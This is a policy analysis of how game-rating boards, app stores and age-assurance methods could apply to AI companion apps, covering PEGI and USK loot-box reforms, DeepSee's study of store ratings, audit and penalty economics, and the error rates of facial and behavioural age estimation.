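When PEGI announced the criteria in March 2026, Reed Smith told its clients that existing games would keep their ratings unless an update changed them. By June PEGI had decided to re-rate some existing games anyway, and it began in October. According to policy manager Connor Hinde, quoted in VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026), this affects games sold only digitally that contain paid random items and are currently rated 3, 7 or 12. All of them move to 16. Pokémon Go, Pokémon Trading Card Game Pocket, Mario Kart Tour and Zenless Zone Zero were among the first to be re-rated.

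PEGI did not re-rate most games on disc because they have a limited lifespan. Re-rating a football game from 2023 would achieve little when the 2027 edition is about to replace it, but an online game can run for a decade and change constantly.

PEGI could not do the same for pressure to return. It could find the games with loot boxes because it had labelled them for years, but it had no record of which games punished players for staying away. If operators of companion products had to register features such as memory and unprompted messages now, a board that later restricted one of those features would know which products to re-rate.

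### Germany's discount for safeguards

Germany's ratings board, USK, has let functions affect age ratings since January 2023, after a reform of the country's youth protection law. Its method relies more on judgement than PEGI's does. Under the guidelines of USK (2022), a panel first rates the content. It then checks the functions the publisher has declared, counting only lasting features of the game itself, not those of the surrounding platform. If a label seems insufficient, the panel estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be. A function that players can't avoid, or that is central to the game, can count for more. The panel has to consider vulnerable children as well as average ones, though not extreme cases.

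Last, the board considers safeguards such as spending limits, limits on playing time, or default settings suited to a child's age. It raises the age rating only if a considerable risk remains despite them, according to USK's *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Konsultation zur Folgenabschätzung des Gesetzes über digitale Fairness* (2025), its response to an EU consultation on consumer law.

Bird & Bird quotes USK's managing director, Elisabeth Secker, as saying that at least one of the new criteria applied to about 30% of submitted games, and that about a third of those got a higher age rating. The share of all submitted games rated higher was therefore roughly one in ten. Steininger, in GamesMarket, puts it at a third of all games, which seems to conflate the two figures. USK's own submission gives over 30%, but only among games with online functions.

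Offering lower ratings for safeguards has had much less effect. In Germany, USK can give a game a lower rating if spending is off by default and a parent has to turn it on. PEGI has copied the idea and can lower its 12 rating for limited offers to 7. But PEGI told the June briefing that USK had seen only one game use the option in two years.

The likely reason is that a publisher that turns spending off by default loses sales to every player whose parent never opens the settings, and gains only a lower age rating. Some companies do it anyway. Ubisoft, for example, blocks purchases on child accounts unless a parent allows them, according to Ask About Games. A companion operator would face much the same choice over notifications, which bring users back. The German record suggests that few operators would switch them off in exchange for a lower age rating. California's SB 1119, which requires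 them to be off by default for minors, seems more likely to work.

### Why the American board refused

The ESRB, which rates games in North America, has no plans to follow PEGI. A spokesperson told PC Gamer that its age ratings reflect a game's content and the context in which the game presents it. The ESRB's research found that parents want to know in advance about online communication and spending but could be confused if these features changed the age category, so it lists them separately. *Introducing a New Interactive Element* describes how the ESRB began putting notices about purchases and contact with other users on physical games in April 2018. The ESRB advises parents to manage both with parental controls.

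The worry that these ratings will confuse parents is reasonable. A 16 on a war game and a 16 on a football game warn of different things, and a parent who finds the football game's rating silly may start to ignore the war game's. PEGI therefore prints the reason with the number, as in "PEGI 16 – Paid random items". This helps parents who read the small print, and the rest still see the number.

A survey of 5,114 European parents whose children play games, presented by PEGI (2026), suggests that age ratings matter to parents. About 80% recognised the age symbols. Of those, half said they always followed the symbols when buying a game for a child, and another quarter said they used them but didn't always follow them. These are parents' own accounts, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

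The ESRB's approach would leave very little to rate in a companion chatbot. A character that never swears and avoids sex and violence could get the lowest age category while telling a nine-year-old every night that it misses them. Any warning about those messages would have to come from the notice beside the rating.

### Australia's milder rule

Australia's rules took effect in September 2024. A game that sells chance-based items is rated at least M, which means the government doesn't recommend it for under-15s. A game with simulated gambling, such as a casino game, is rated R 18+. Vixio's *Australia Toughens Game Ratings For Loot Boxes, Simulated Gambling* explains that the M rating is only advice, while R 18+ legally restricts sale and hire to adults. A 13-year-old in Australia can therefore buy a football game with card packs that a British shop would have to refuse to sell them.

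A game feature counts as a loot box if the player pays real money, directly or indirectly, for a random item of unknown value. Australian Classification says a Monopoly-style game doesn't count just because it has dice and money. Even so, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth found it uncertain whether the rule covers chance mechanics that differ from a typical loot box. A rule on flattery by AI companions would leave far more room for dispute than one on random purchases.

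### Sixteen without hard evidence

PEGI acknowledged that its case was weak. According to notes of the June briefing, academics had pointed out that there was no hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but those involved still agreed on 16. The Australian government, by contrast, says research shows that games with gambling-like features can increase the risk of gambling harm and poor mental health. IGEA, which represents the Australian games industry, told the government that the M minimum had no evidence base. It also argued that loot boxes aren't gambling because the player always gets a prize.

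These positions conflict less than they seem to. People who already like gambling might buy more loot boxes, so studies could find a real link between gambling and loot boxes without showing that loot boxes cause harm. The evidence linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness has the same weakness.

The choice of 16 is also approximate, because PEGI has only five age ratings and 16 is the only one between 12 and 18.

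The decision is easy to defend as a precaution because a mistake would do little harm. If loot boxes turn out to be harmless, some 13-year-olds will have had to ask a parent to buy them a football game. Parents seem to want that role: in PEGI's survey, 52% preferred to have the final say on restrictions, and another 23% would let an outside body decide if they could overrule it. The same reasoning supports setting ages for companion features on limited evidence, provided that parents can override them. It offers much less support for a rule like New York's, which parents cannot relax.

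### Asking a companion app the same questions

PEGI's criteria work because each describes something a developer built and an examiner can find. Several companion features are like that.

| Question for the operator | Would a yes or no settle it? | Nearest game criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the app send messages urging an absent user to return? | Yes | USK's "pressure to play excessively" |
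| Do users lose a streak or a relationship level by staying away? | Yes | PEGI's 12 for punishing absence |
| Is memory of earlier sessions on by default? | Yes | The discount for spending that is off by default |
| Does the app sell gifts or outfits for a limited time? | Yes | PEGI's 12 for limited offers |
| Does the character claim a body or a childhood? | Only if its written profile includes one | None |
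| Does the character flatter users or act hurt when they leave? | No | None |

The German criteria nearly cover the first question. USK lists push messages, comeback gifts and the loss of a character among the features that can pressure players to return. PEGI's rule is narrower. If the bookshop character said it cried because the user stayed away for two days, PEGI's 12 for punishing absence would not apply, because the user would have lost no content or status. A 10-year-old might still find the tears a worse punishment than losing a few points.

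The last two questions are harder to answer. A game developer knows whether the shop sells card packs, but a companion operator can't truthfully promise that a character will never say "don't go". A board could ask whether the operator has instructed the character to express affection, and demand to see the instructions. This would catch deliberate design but miss warmth that comes from the model's training. A questionnaire with only the easy questions would leave out much of the feature that most clearly affects attachment.

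USK's method is better suited to rating warmth because a panel can weigh a feature without quantifying it. An affectionate personality is both unavoidable and central in a companion app, so the German guidelines would let a panel give it heavy weight. However, raters agree poorly about empathy, so one panel might rate a character 12 and another might rate the same character 16.

A board of USK's size could probably manage the examinations. It handled 1,675 games in 2025, about five times the number of dedicated companion apps that researchers counted that July. Apps that let users create their own characters would be harder to examine. They resemble Fortnite, which now hosts tens of thousands of games. A board could at best examine each app's platform and a sample of its characters.

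Neither PEGI's new criteria nor USK's published labels include AI chat. USK's "chats" label refers to exchanges with other players. PEGI is still introducing its criteria into the eleventh version of the IARC questionnaire, which may contain questions that its summary leaves out. If a board extended PEGI's rule on unrestricted communication to cover conversations with an AI, a companion without a report button would be rated 18. The operator could avoid that rating by adding the button, without changing anything the character says.

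Any new question would also need someone to enforce the answer. PEGI has that enforcement on consoles, where a publisher can't release a game without a rating. Apple uses its own system instead, and Steam, the large PC game store, lets publishers decide whether to show a PEGI rating. PEGI's staff say that some developers are moving to Steam because it has fewer rules. A companion operator could avoid stores entirely by offering its chatbot through a website.

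## Self-declared ratings in the app stores

Google Play and Apple's App Store require an age rating for every app, so the companion apps they carry already have one. In most cases, the developer fills in a form and software, not an examiner, turns the answers into an age rating.

### The form behind Google Play

Suppose a small company wants to publish the bookshop character on Android. In Play Console, Google's website for developers, it picks a category for the app and answers the IARC questionnaire. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* explains that the site then shows the developer the resulting ratings. The developer can submit them or, if they don't seem to fit the app, start a new questionnaire. This helps developers correct honest mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest developer find out which answer causes a high rating before submitting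 anything.

Developers receive the ratings immediately. According to IARC, an algorithm for each participating board applies that board's standards to the developer's questionnaire answers. The same app gets an ESRB rating for the Americas, a PEGI rating for most of Europe and a USK rating for Germany. Developers pay nothing because the stores cover the cost. Developers can reuse the ratings in other stores that use IARC, so one wrong answer can affect an app's ratings in several stores.

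Little in the published standards concerns companionship. The rating descriptions on Google's page mostly cover violence, sex, bad language, drugs, gambling and frightening scenes. IARC adds notices about purchases, contact with other users, location sharing and internet access, but has none for conversation with an AI. As with the ESRB's own ratings, an affectionate character that avoids the rated subjects could get the lowest rating even if its developer describes it honestly. PEGI has a "parental guidance" symbol for apps without predefined content, such as streaming services. A chatbot also fits that description, but parents would learn from the symbol only that something unsuitable might come up.

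Most checking happens after publication. IARC says that its boards monitor ratings and that stores promptly apply corrections, and the ESRB says it can test products when they are released. A board can override a rating, and the developer can appeal. If a developer has misrepresented an app, Google may reject an update, or suspend or remove the app. But IARC says more than 19 million games and apps have its ratings, so the boards are unlikely to have tested more than a small fraction.

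Google also requires developers to complete a new questionnaire whenever a change to the app would affect their answers. The developer of a companion app may not notice such a change, since a new language model can make a character more flirtatious without adding a feature.

It isn't obvious who is responsible when a rating is wrong. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* investigated "nudify" apps, which can turn photos of people into fake nudes. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. A Google spokesperson responded that IARC, not Google, sets the age ratings on Google Play. But IARC relies on what developers tell it, and Google decides whether an app stays in its store.

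### Apple's form

Apple has its own questionnaire, described in *Set an app age rating*. The developer first ticks the app's controls and capabilities, such as parental controls or unrestricted web access. For most kinds of sensitive content, the developer then states how often it appears. Apple calculates a rating, which the developer can raise but not lower. If the app's terms of use set a higher minimum age, the developer must raise the rating to match.

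In July 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ tiers with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and kept 4+ and 9+, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). Devices with older software still show the old tiers, and Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* lists both scales. A single answer from the developer can be enough to put an app in a high tier.

| Developer's answer | Old scale | New scale |
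| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent sexual content | 17+ | 18+ |
| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 17+ | 16+ |
| Unrestricted web access | 17+ | 16+ |
| Infrequent sexual content | 12+ | 13+ |
| Health or wellness topics | Not listed | 9+ |
| Romantic or sexual companion | Not listed | 18+ |

Apple tells developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they work out how often sensitive content appears in their apps, 9to5Mac reported. That frequency is hard to state honestly for a companion because it depends on the user. One person might discuss only novels with a bookshop character, while another flirts with it every evening.

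Since 16 November 2026, Apple has also required developers to declare whether their app includes a virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Answering yes means a rating of at least 18+. Every app must have an answer by 12 January 2027, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apple's definition covers both generated and scripted exchanges. It is based on what the companion does, so a developer couldn't avoid it just by relabelling the character, as might be possible under China's ban on virtual partners.

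Apple doesn't ask about memory, expressed emotion, a synthetic voice or a persona that stays platonic. Its "messaging and chat" item refers to users talking to each other. The bookshop character could be rated 4+ if it avoided romance and other sensitive subjects, or 9+ if it also gave advice on self-care. Yet California's SB 1119 will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop it from telling a child that it has feelings.

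Apple's staff also review apps before they go on sale. Apple says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in the previous year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. It can remove an app that changes its behaviour after approval, and expel the developer. Apple may also tell a developer to update an app's rating in its Korean store if South Korea's game-rating board rates the app differently.

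### Ratings on 4,346 listings

The largest count of companion apps' ratings comes from DeepSee, which screens apps and websites for advertisers and therefore benefits if advertisers distrust the stores' own ratings. The marketing news site PPC Land describes the study, which DeepSee last updated on 15 July 2026.

DeepSee collected store data on AI chatbots built around a persistent persona and an ongoing relationship. It found 1,464 listings on Google Play and 2,882 in Apple's store, a total of 4,346 that counts apps in both stores twice. It classed a listing as open to minors if it was rated Teen or lower on Google Play, or 12+ or lower in Apple's store. By that measure, 2,589 listings (60%) were open to minors, including about 77% of those on Google Play and 51% of those in Apple's store.

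More than a third of the Apple listings (1,058) were rated 4+, the lowest rating. One of these was called "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend". On Google Play, "Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI" was rated Everyone.

DeepSee compared names, descriptions and ratings but did not test how thousands of chatbots talk, so the 60% figure doesn't measure the share of ratings that are wrong. A companion that avoids sex and violence may deserve a Teen rating under the existing rules. Names like these make it very likely that some ratings are wrong, but testers would have to talk to a random sample of the apps to find out how many.

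The 60% figure also gives an app with ten users as much weight as Character.AI. Apple looks better when apps are weighted by popularity. Apps rated 17+ made up 49% of its companion listings but had received 81% of the user reviews, DeepSee's rough measure of popularity. On Google Play, even some of the most popular apps had low age ratings. Character.AI and Talkie, with 50 million downloads each, were both rated Teen.

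DeepSee found 306 apps listed in both stores. Of these, 106, including Character.AI and Replika, were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ at Apple, while only four were the other way round. PPC Land concludes that developers declare the same product suitable for a 13-year-old in one store and only for adults in the other.

That may be true of some developers, but others could have answered both forms honestly. The forms differ in their questions and in the ages assigned to the answers. For example, unrestricted web access alone led to a 17+ on Apple's old scale, and loot boxes now lead to 9+ at Apple and 16 at PEGI. Careless answers would probably have produced errors in both directions, so a split of 106 to four suggests a systematic difference between the forms or in how strictly the stores check them. Either way, the rating a parent sees depends on which phone the child has.

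### Ratings that fell

DeepSee also found 56 ratings that had changed on Google Play, most of which had gone up. PolyBuzz, for example, went from Teen to Mature 17+. Replika's rating fell, and "Mila: AI Roleplay Game" went from Mature 17+ to Everyone. On Apple's App Store, 252 ratings changed. Of these, 120 rose and 132 fell, including 57 that went from 17+ to 4+.

Apple's change of tiers can't explain these 57 by itself. Apple recalculated every app's rating from the developer's earlier answers, and every answer that had led to 17+ now leads to 16+ or 18+. An app that dropped to 4+ must therefore have had different answers, unless the data are wrong.

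However, the overhaul may have prompted developers to change their answers. Apple added required questions and said it would block updates to apps whose developers had not answered them by 31 January 2026. Thousands of developers would have had to reopen a form they might not have looked at for years. Some may have corrected mistakes, and others may have noticed that a different answer gave a better rating. The nearly even split between rises and falls is consistent with both happening.

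A fall from 17+ to 4+ can be honest. An app rated 17+ only because it included a web browser could drop straight to 4+ once the browser was removed. PPC Land treats the falls as a sign that ratings follow developers' incentives while the product stays the same. DeepSee's data show that the apps stayed on sale, but not whether their behavior changed. An operator might have added a filter against sexual content, for example. To tell an honest correction from a convenient one, a store would need to keep the old answers and ask the developer what had changed.

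### Loot boxes as a test of self-declaration

Self-declaration is easier to test on games, because anyone who plays a game for long enough can find out whether it sells random items. In 2020 the ESRB and PEGI introduced a warning label for games that do, and IARC later adopted it. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) reports two studies of whether games had the label.

The first compared the two boards. They define loot boxes in effectively the same way, so they should label the same games, but 60.6% of the games labelled by at least one board were not labelled by the other. Most of the disagreement arose because the ESRB refused to label older games, and a fairer method of comparison reduced the rate to 16.1%. Xiao found only five cases in which a board was at fault for missing loot boxes, and the boards admitted to two of them. Xiao concluded that consumers can generally rely on both boards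 for newly released games.

The second study looked at Google Play, where the label depends on the developer's answers. Xiao took popular games that earlier research had found to contain loot boxes and checked which displayed the label. Xiao then replayed only the unlabelled games, to confirm that they still sold random items. The label was missing from 71% of the games with loot boxes.

This doesn't mean that 71% of developers lied, because IARC required the label only for games submitted for rating after February 2022. Many older hits could omit it and still follow IARC's policy. Xiao counts them as non-compliant anyway, because a parent looking at the store page gets no warning either way. The sample included only high-earning games, so obscure ones might do better or worse.

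PEGI went back and labelled many older games, but admitted that it had not solved enforcement on mobile phones. The ESRB and IARC refused to change their policies on older games. Apple's store had no way to declare loot boxes in 2023, though its form now includes a question about them.

These gaps can still affect ratings. PEGI uses its labels to find the older games it is moving to 16, so a game that never received a label might keep its old rating.

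Companion features such as flattery would be a harder test, because even an honest developer may not know the right answer.

### What a low rating is worth

A lower rating can give an app more users. In the European Economic Area, the UK, Australia, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland, Google Play stops users it has identified as minors from getting apps rated 18+, and hides or filters those apps in search. Apple's parental controls also rely on ratings. According to PPC Land, advertisers use ratings to avoid risky apps. Free versions of companion apps depend on advertising, and well under 5% of companion users pay for a subscription, so these apps need large audiences.

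Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI with his wife in Romania, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that "if you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails," which he called irresponsible. He had raised his app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16, but thought stronger age verification would only drive users away. His case suggests that some developers will voluntarily declare a higher minimum age, at least when users don't have to prove their age.

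Big companies have more reason to rate their apps carefully than the makers of obscure girlfriend apps do. Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Chai and Replika all had 17+ ratings in Apple's App Store. A company facing lawsuits over children's deaths would look very bad if it had claimed that its app suited four-year-olds.

Stores sometimes act only after outsiders complain. Apple removed 15 nudify apps after the Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News told the company about them, and Google removed seven. My Mobile India's *Report Highlights Inappropriate Apps Rated Safe for Young Kids* describes a report by two American child-safety groups that found over 200 inappropriate apps with child-friendly ratings in Apple's store, including AI girlfriend apps. Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) says that every chatbot it tested broke the stores' policies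 but remained available. All of these groups campaign for stricter rules and looked for bad cases, so their findings show that wrong ratings can stay in place, but not how common they are.

The stores also have a conflict of interest. Apple takes a commission on purchases in the apps it polices, so removing a popular app costs it money. But it has a reputation for safety to protect, which may matter more to it than the revenue from any one companion app.

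An e-mail from Apple, quoted in the developer forum thread *Cannot Update Age Rating*, warned that under a Texas law a new age rating would count as a "significant change" to an app, which might require the developer to go through a new consent process. The rule makes sense when an app becomes less suitable for children, but it may discourage developers from correcting ratings that were too low from the start.

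A wrong rating does more damage when an operator has no other protection. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi from July to September 2025. All four services relied on store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both, and none had robust age checks.

### Examiners, audits and penalties

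The most obvious remedy is to have examiners rate companion apps as they rate games on disc. Xiao's results suggest that examiners rarely miss a feature as clearly defined as a loot box. But under DeepSee's broad definition there are about 4,040 companion apps, after allowing for overlap between the stores, rather than a few hundred. A board working at the pace of Germany's USK would need more than two years to examine each of them once.

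Examining only the popular apps would be much more practical. On Google Play, 1,265 of DeepSee's 1,464 listings had 100,000 downloads or fewer. Together they had at most 126.5 million of the roughly 610 million downloads, so the other 199 accounted for at least 79%. A board could examine those in a few months. This would leave out new apps that weren't yet popular, so the board would need a trigger for examining them as they grew, such as the user thresholds in China's rules.

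Random audits would suit the rest. An auditor could pick 400 listings at random, open accounts, talk with the characters and check the developers' answers against what happens. If 80 ratings were wrong, the error rate among all the listings would probably be between 16% and 24%. That estimate would be more useful than more shocking examples. A yearly audit would also show whether a reform such as Apple's new question had worked.

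Audits can't deter false ratings without penalties. Suppose a false answer earns a developer an extra $10,000 a year, and auditors check one listing in 20 each year. The penalty must be more than $200,000 for the expected loss to exceed the gain. If auditors only correct the rating, the developer keeps the money already earned, so lying would still be profitable even if they checked every app.

Few small developers could pay $200,000, and they might abandon an app and publish another under a new name. Stores could instead audit suspicious listings more often. If the chance of an audit were one in two, a penalty of just over $20,000 would be enough. A store could start with apps that have "girlfriend" in the name and a 4+ rating, or with the 110 apps that minors can get in one store but not in the other. These signals are easy to check but would sometimes be wrong, so the store should test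 an app before punishing its developer. A penalty for a false answer must also allow for honest mistakes, particularly about warmth or flattery, where trained raters disagree.

Legal duties may work better than a store's own rules. Xiao cites earlier research on rules requiring games to tell players the odds of getting each item from a loot box. Among the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in the UK, where only Apple required this, 64% of those with loot boxes disclosed the odds. In mainland China, where the law required it, the figure was 95.6%. The two markets differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Publishing odds is also a simple duty that anyone can check, unlike a promise that a character won't encourage dependence.

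App stores elsewhere could also check, as China's do, that each companion service has a safety assessment. A clerk or a program could do this for thousands of apps, since it requires no judgement about what the characters say. The check could keep out anonymous developers who have never filed anything. But the provider writes the assessment, so a store that checks only whether the document exists could still list an app whose provider lied in it.

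## Checking users' ages

An 18+ rating keeps a 14-year-old out of a companion app only if the app store or the operator knows the user is 14. Methods of finding out a user's age are called age assurance, and they range from asking for a birth date to analysing a face. Every method produces errors, and the size of those errors limits how many age tiers a rating system can enforce.

| Method | What it takes in | How it errs |
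| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | Admits any child who gives a false date |
| Documents | A passport or licence, often with a selfie to match | Shuts out people without documents; can admit someone using a borrowed one |
| Facial estimation | A selfie or short video | Is often wrong by two or three years |
| Prediction from behaviour | Topics, hours of use, account history | Has little to go on when an account is new |
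| Age signal | An age band from the phone or app store | Repeats any false age entered at set-up |

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria European Union guidelines use to judge age checks: accuracy, reliability in real use, resistance to circumvention, intrusiveness and fairness between groups. Self-declaration intrudes very little but is so easy to get round that British rules for pornography sites don't accept it. Identity documents give an exact birth date, but users have to show them to a company they may not trust.

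German law requires stronger age checks for more harmful content. A provider of hardcore pornography must reliably identify each user and authenticate them again at every visit. For material rated 16, a lighter check such as an identity card number can be enough. A rating system for companions could similarly require a document check for erotic role-play and a lighter check for characters that are only affectionate.

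### Estimating age from a face

The US standards institute NIST tests facial age estimation on millions of photos from police, visa, immigration and border records. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, with updates to August 2025. For people aged 18 to 24, one of the better algorithms, from Regula, was wrong by an average of 2.0 years on mugshots and 2.6 years on visa photos. Another was wrong by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photos. Accuracy also varied with sex and region of birth, and no algorithm was best for everyone. The tests did not cover make-up, disguises or other tricks, so a teenager trying to look older may get past an age check more often than these figures suggest.

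To measure how often minors pass as adults, which an average error doesn't show, NIST uses a rule from British shops called Challenge 25. Under this rule, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove that they are over 18. The false positive rate is the share of under-18s whom the software estimates to be over 25. The lowest rate in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The threshold of 25 helps keep that rate low, but it also means that most 20-year-olds have to prove their age some other way.

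### Why several age lines are harder than one

A margin of seven years is too wide for narrow age bands. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives results from October 2024 for 13- to 16-year-olds. An algorithm from the British company Yoti had the smallest average error for this group, at 1.88 years, but its true positive rate was only 0.57, meaning it failed to place about 43% of these teenagers in the right band. It also put about 8% of 8- to 12-year-olds in the teenage band. Newer algorithms may do better, but narrow bands are difficult for them too.

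Suppose the software's age estimates are off by an average of two years in either direction and the errors follow a bell curve, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. The software would correctly place someone aged 14 and a half, the middle of the 13-to-15 band, only about 45% of the time. For someone who has just turned 17, the middle of the 16-to-17 band, it would be correct about 31% of the time. With a single line at 18, it would mistake the younger user for an adult about 8% of the time and the older one about 34% of the time.

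Raising the threshold to 25 would cut both of those last figures to less than 0.1% on the same assumptions. Real software makes more large errors than a bell curve implies, as NIST's 1.7% shows, but the margin still helps a great deal. It is practical because adults who fail the face check can usually show a document, but a 14-year-old whom the software takes for 12 may not have one.

The effect of these mistakes depends on which protections change at each age threshold. Under California's SB 1119, a 15-year-old whom an operator takes for 16 might get memory switched on by default. If the operator takes the same 15-year-old for an adult, the child loses all the protections for minors. A rating system could therefore tolerate a fair amount of confusion between neighbouring teenage tiers, as long as those tiers have similar protections and the system reliably distinguishes minors from adults.

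### Age bands from the phone

An operating system can supply narrow age bands without estimating anyone's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how this works under California's Digital Age Assurance Act. The system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account on the device. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

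This suits small companies because they don't have to build or buy their own age check. Nomi's operator, for example, told the Australian regulator that it had seven staff in total. It also spares users from showing their face or passport to every app they try.

But the Act doesn't require proof of the age entered at set-up, so the signal is still a declaration, made earlier and to a different company. That can be an improvement, because a parent setting up a 12-year-old's phone has more reason to enter the true age than a 12-year-old signing up for a chatbot alone. The signal can be wrong if the child set up the phone or uses an adult's tablet.

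A chatbot opened in a web browser may receive no age signal. In that case, the operator has to meet a stricter standard, which California's attorney general is still defining. The draft rules allow facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration. A teenager could therefore face a stricter check on a chatbot's website than in its app.

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation, and its draft rules would allow largely the same techniques. In Texas, Apple began applying age assurance to new accounts in June 2026, PPC Land reports.

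### Predicting age from behaviour

ChatGPT uses people's activity to help estimate whether they are minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general conversation topics. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get the teenage version if the system judges them to be under 18 or they give an age between 13 and 17. The system therefore only needs to predict whether a user is under 18, not their exact age.

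OpenAI gives no error rate in any of these documents, but the press has reported some. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) puts the error rate at more than 10%. Both figures date from early 2026, and the system may have improved since.

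The errors affected what OpenAI released. In March 2026 the company dropped a plan to offer erotic chat to verified adults. Its own advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the idea, partly because members expected minors to get past the protections. Axios lists that risk among the reasons for the decision, along with investors' worries after another company's chatbot had produced illegal images. Even with its resources, OpenAI apparently didn't trust its age check enough to put an adults-only feature behind it.

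Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026 also went badly. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but the system moved none of them to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The test period may have been too short for a model that relies on an account's history, and a handful of accounts can't give a reliable error rate. Still, a user saying they are 13 is about as clear a sign of age as such a system is likely to get.

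### A million users

Suppose a companion service has a million users, 15% of them minors. If its age check misses 12% of the minors, the rate reported for ChatGPT, it will miss 18,000 minors. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the adults, a figure assumed for illustration, it will flag 42,500 adults as minors.

| Users | Get the full version | Get the restricted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150,000 minors | 18,000 | 132,000 |
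| 850,000 adults | 807,500 | 42,500 |

The check keeps 88% of minors out of the full version, but about a quarter of the people it restricts are adults. On a service where only 2% of users were minors, the same check would miss 2,400 minors and restrict 49,000 adults, nearly three for every minor it restricted. A check that seems reasonable for an app with many teenage users can therefore be hard to justify for one with few.

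An operator that flags accounts on weaker evidence will catch more minors but also inconvenience more adults. OpenAI says it gives users the safer version when it is unsure of their age.

The figure of 18,000 also leaves out minors who cheat. If one in ten of the restricted minors got an older person to pass the check for them, another 13,200 would reach the full version, for a total of 31,200.

### What companion services have done

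Australia's regulator questioned four companion services, which in mid-2025 relied on app store ratings and the ages users declared. Chai took no action against the under-age users it found, while the other three said they suspended or banned them. Store ratings gave little protection, because Apple enforced them only on devices with parental controls turned on.

Few Australian children seem to have been affected, according to a 2026 survey by the regulator, eSafety. Of the 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 surveyed, 8% had ever used an AI companion and 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. The 2% would be about 50,000 children nationally.

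The services changed considerably after the regulator started asking questions. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and closed its chat to under-18s there. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, which isn't an age check but will deter children who can't pay. Chub AI withdrew from the country. Before it left, it told Australians who searched for some restricted characters to use a VPN, which can hide a user's location.

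Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is the largest test so far of closing a companion product to minors. When the company announced the ban in October 2025, it said it would combine its own age-prediction model with outside checking services. Minors can still browse public chats and create characters. When DeepSee tested the system in 2026, the limits on a declared minor's account held, but access still depended on the birth date the user gave, according to PPC Land. The prediction model may identify some teenagers who give a false age once it has more data on their behaviour, but until then they have full access.

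### Where shut-out users go

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025, is the biggest natural experiment in online age limits. The regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 10 to 17, which means many of those accounts must have been duplicates or inactive. The figure shows that platforms acted, but not how many children stopped using social media, how many opened new accounts or whether anyone was better off.

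Better evidence on whether age checks push users to other sites comes from laws covering pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in American states that had passed such laws with searches in a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. In most of these states the complying site had blocked everyone instead of checking ages, which probably made the shift larger.

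These percentages are calculated from different totals, so they don't mean that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. The data also don't distinguish teenagers from adults, who may have moved because they disliked the checks. But the result suggests a weakness in any rule that only well-known companies obey. Someone shut out of Character.AI can choose from thousands of other companion apps, many with low ratings and no real age check.

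A limit can still reduce total harm even if it drives some minors to an unsafe service. Suppose the restricted version does no harm to the 132,000 minors whom the check restricted in the example above. If a fifth of them leave for an unsafe service, total harm still falls unless that service is more than five times as harmful as the original product. If half of them leave, it only has to be more than twice as harmful. Nobody knows these numbers yet for companions, but the calculation gives operators a reason to offer teenagers a version they will want to keep using. Character.AI took away the conversations that most of its minors presumably came for, while ChatGPT gave minors a version that can still help with homework.

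### Privacy and the cost to adults

Age checks have to cover every user, because an operator can't tell which users are children without also finding out which are adults. The Business Council objected to an earlier version of New York's age-check requirement for this reason, arguing that operators would have to collect sensitive data about all their users, including adults.

The objection is stronger for companions than for most products. A person may have told a companion about an affair, an illness or a sexual interest that they have told no one else about. Many would hesitate to give the same company a passport, however good its privacy policy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that when ChatGPT's age prediction placed some adults in the teenage version, users complained that they had to give up privacy to correct the company's mistake.

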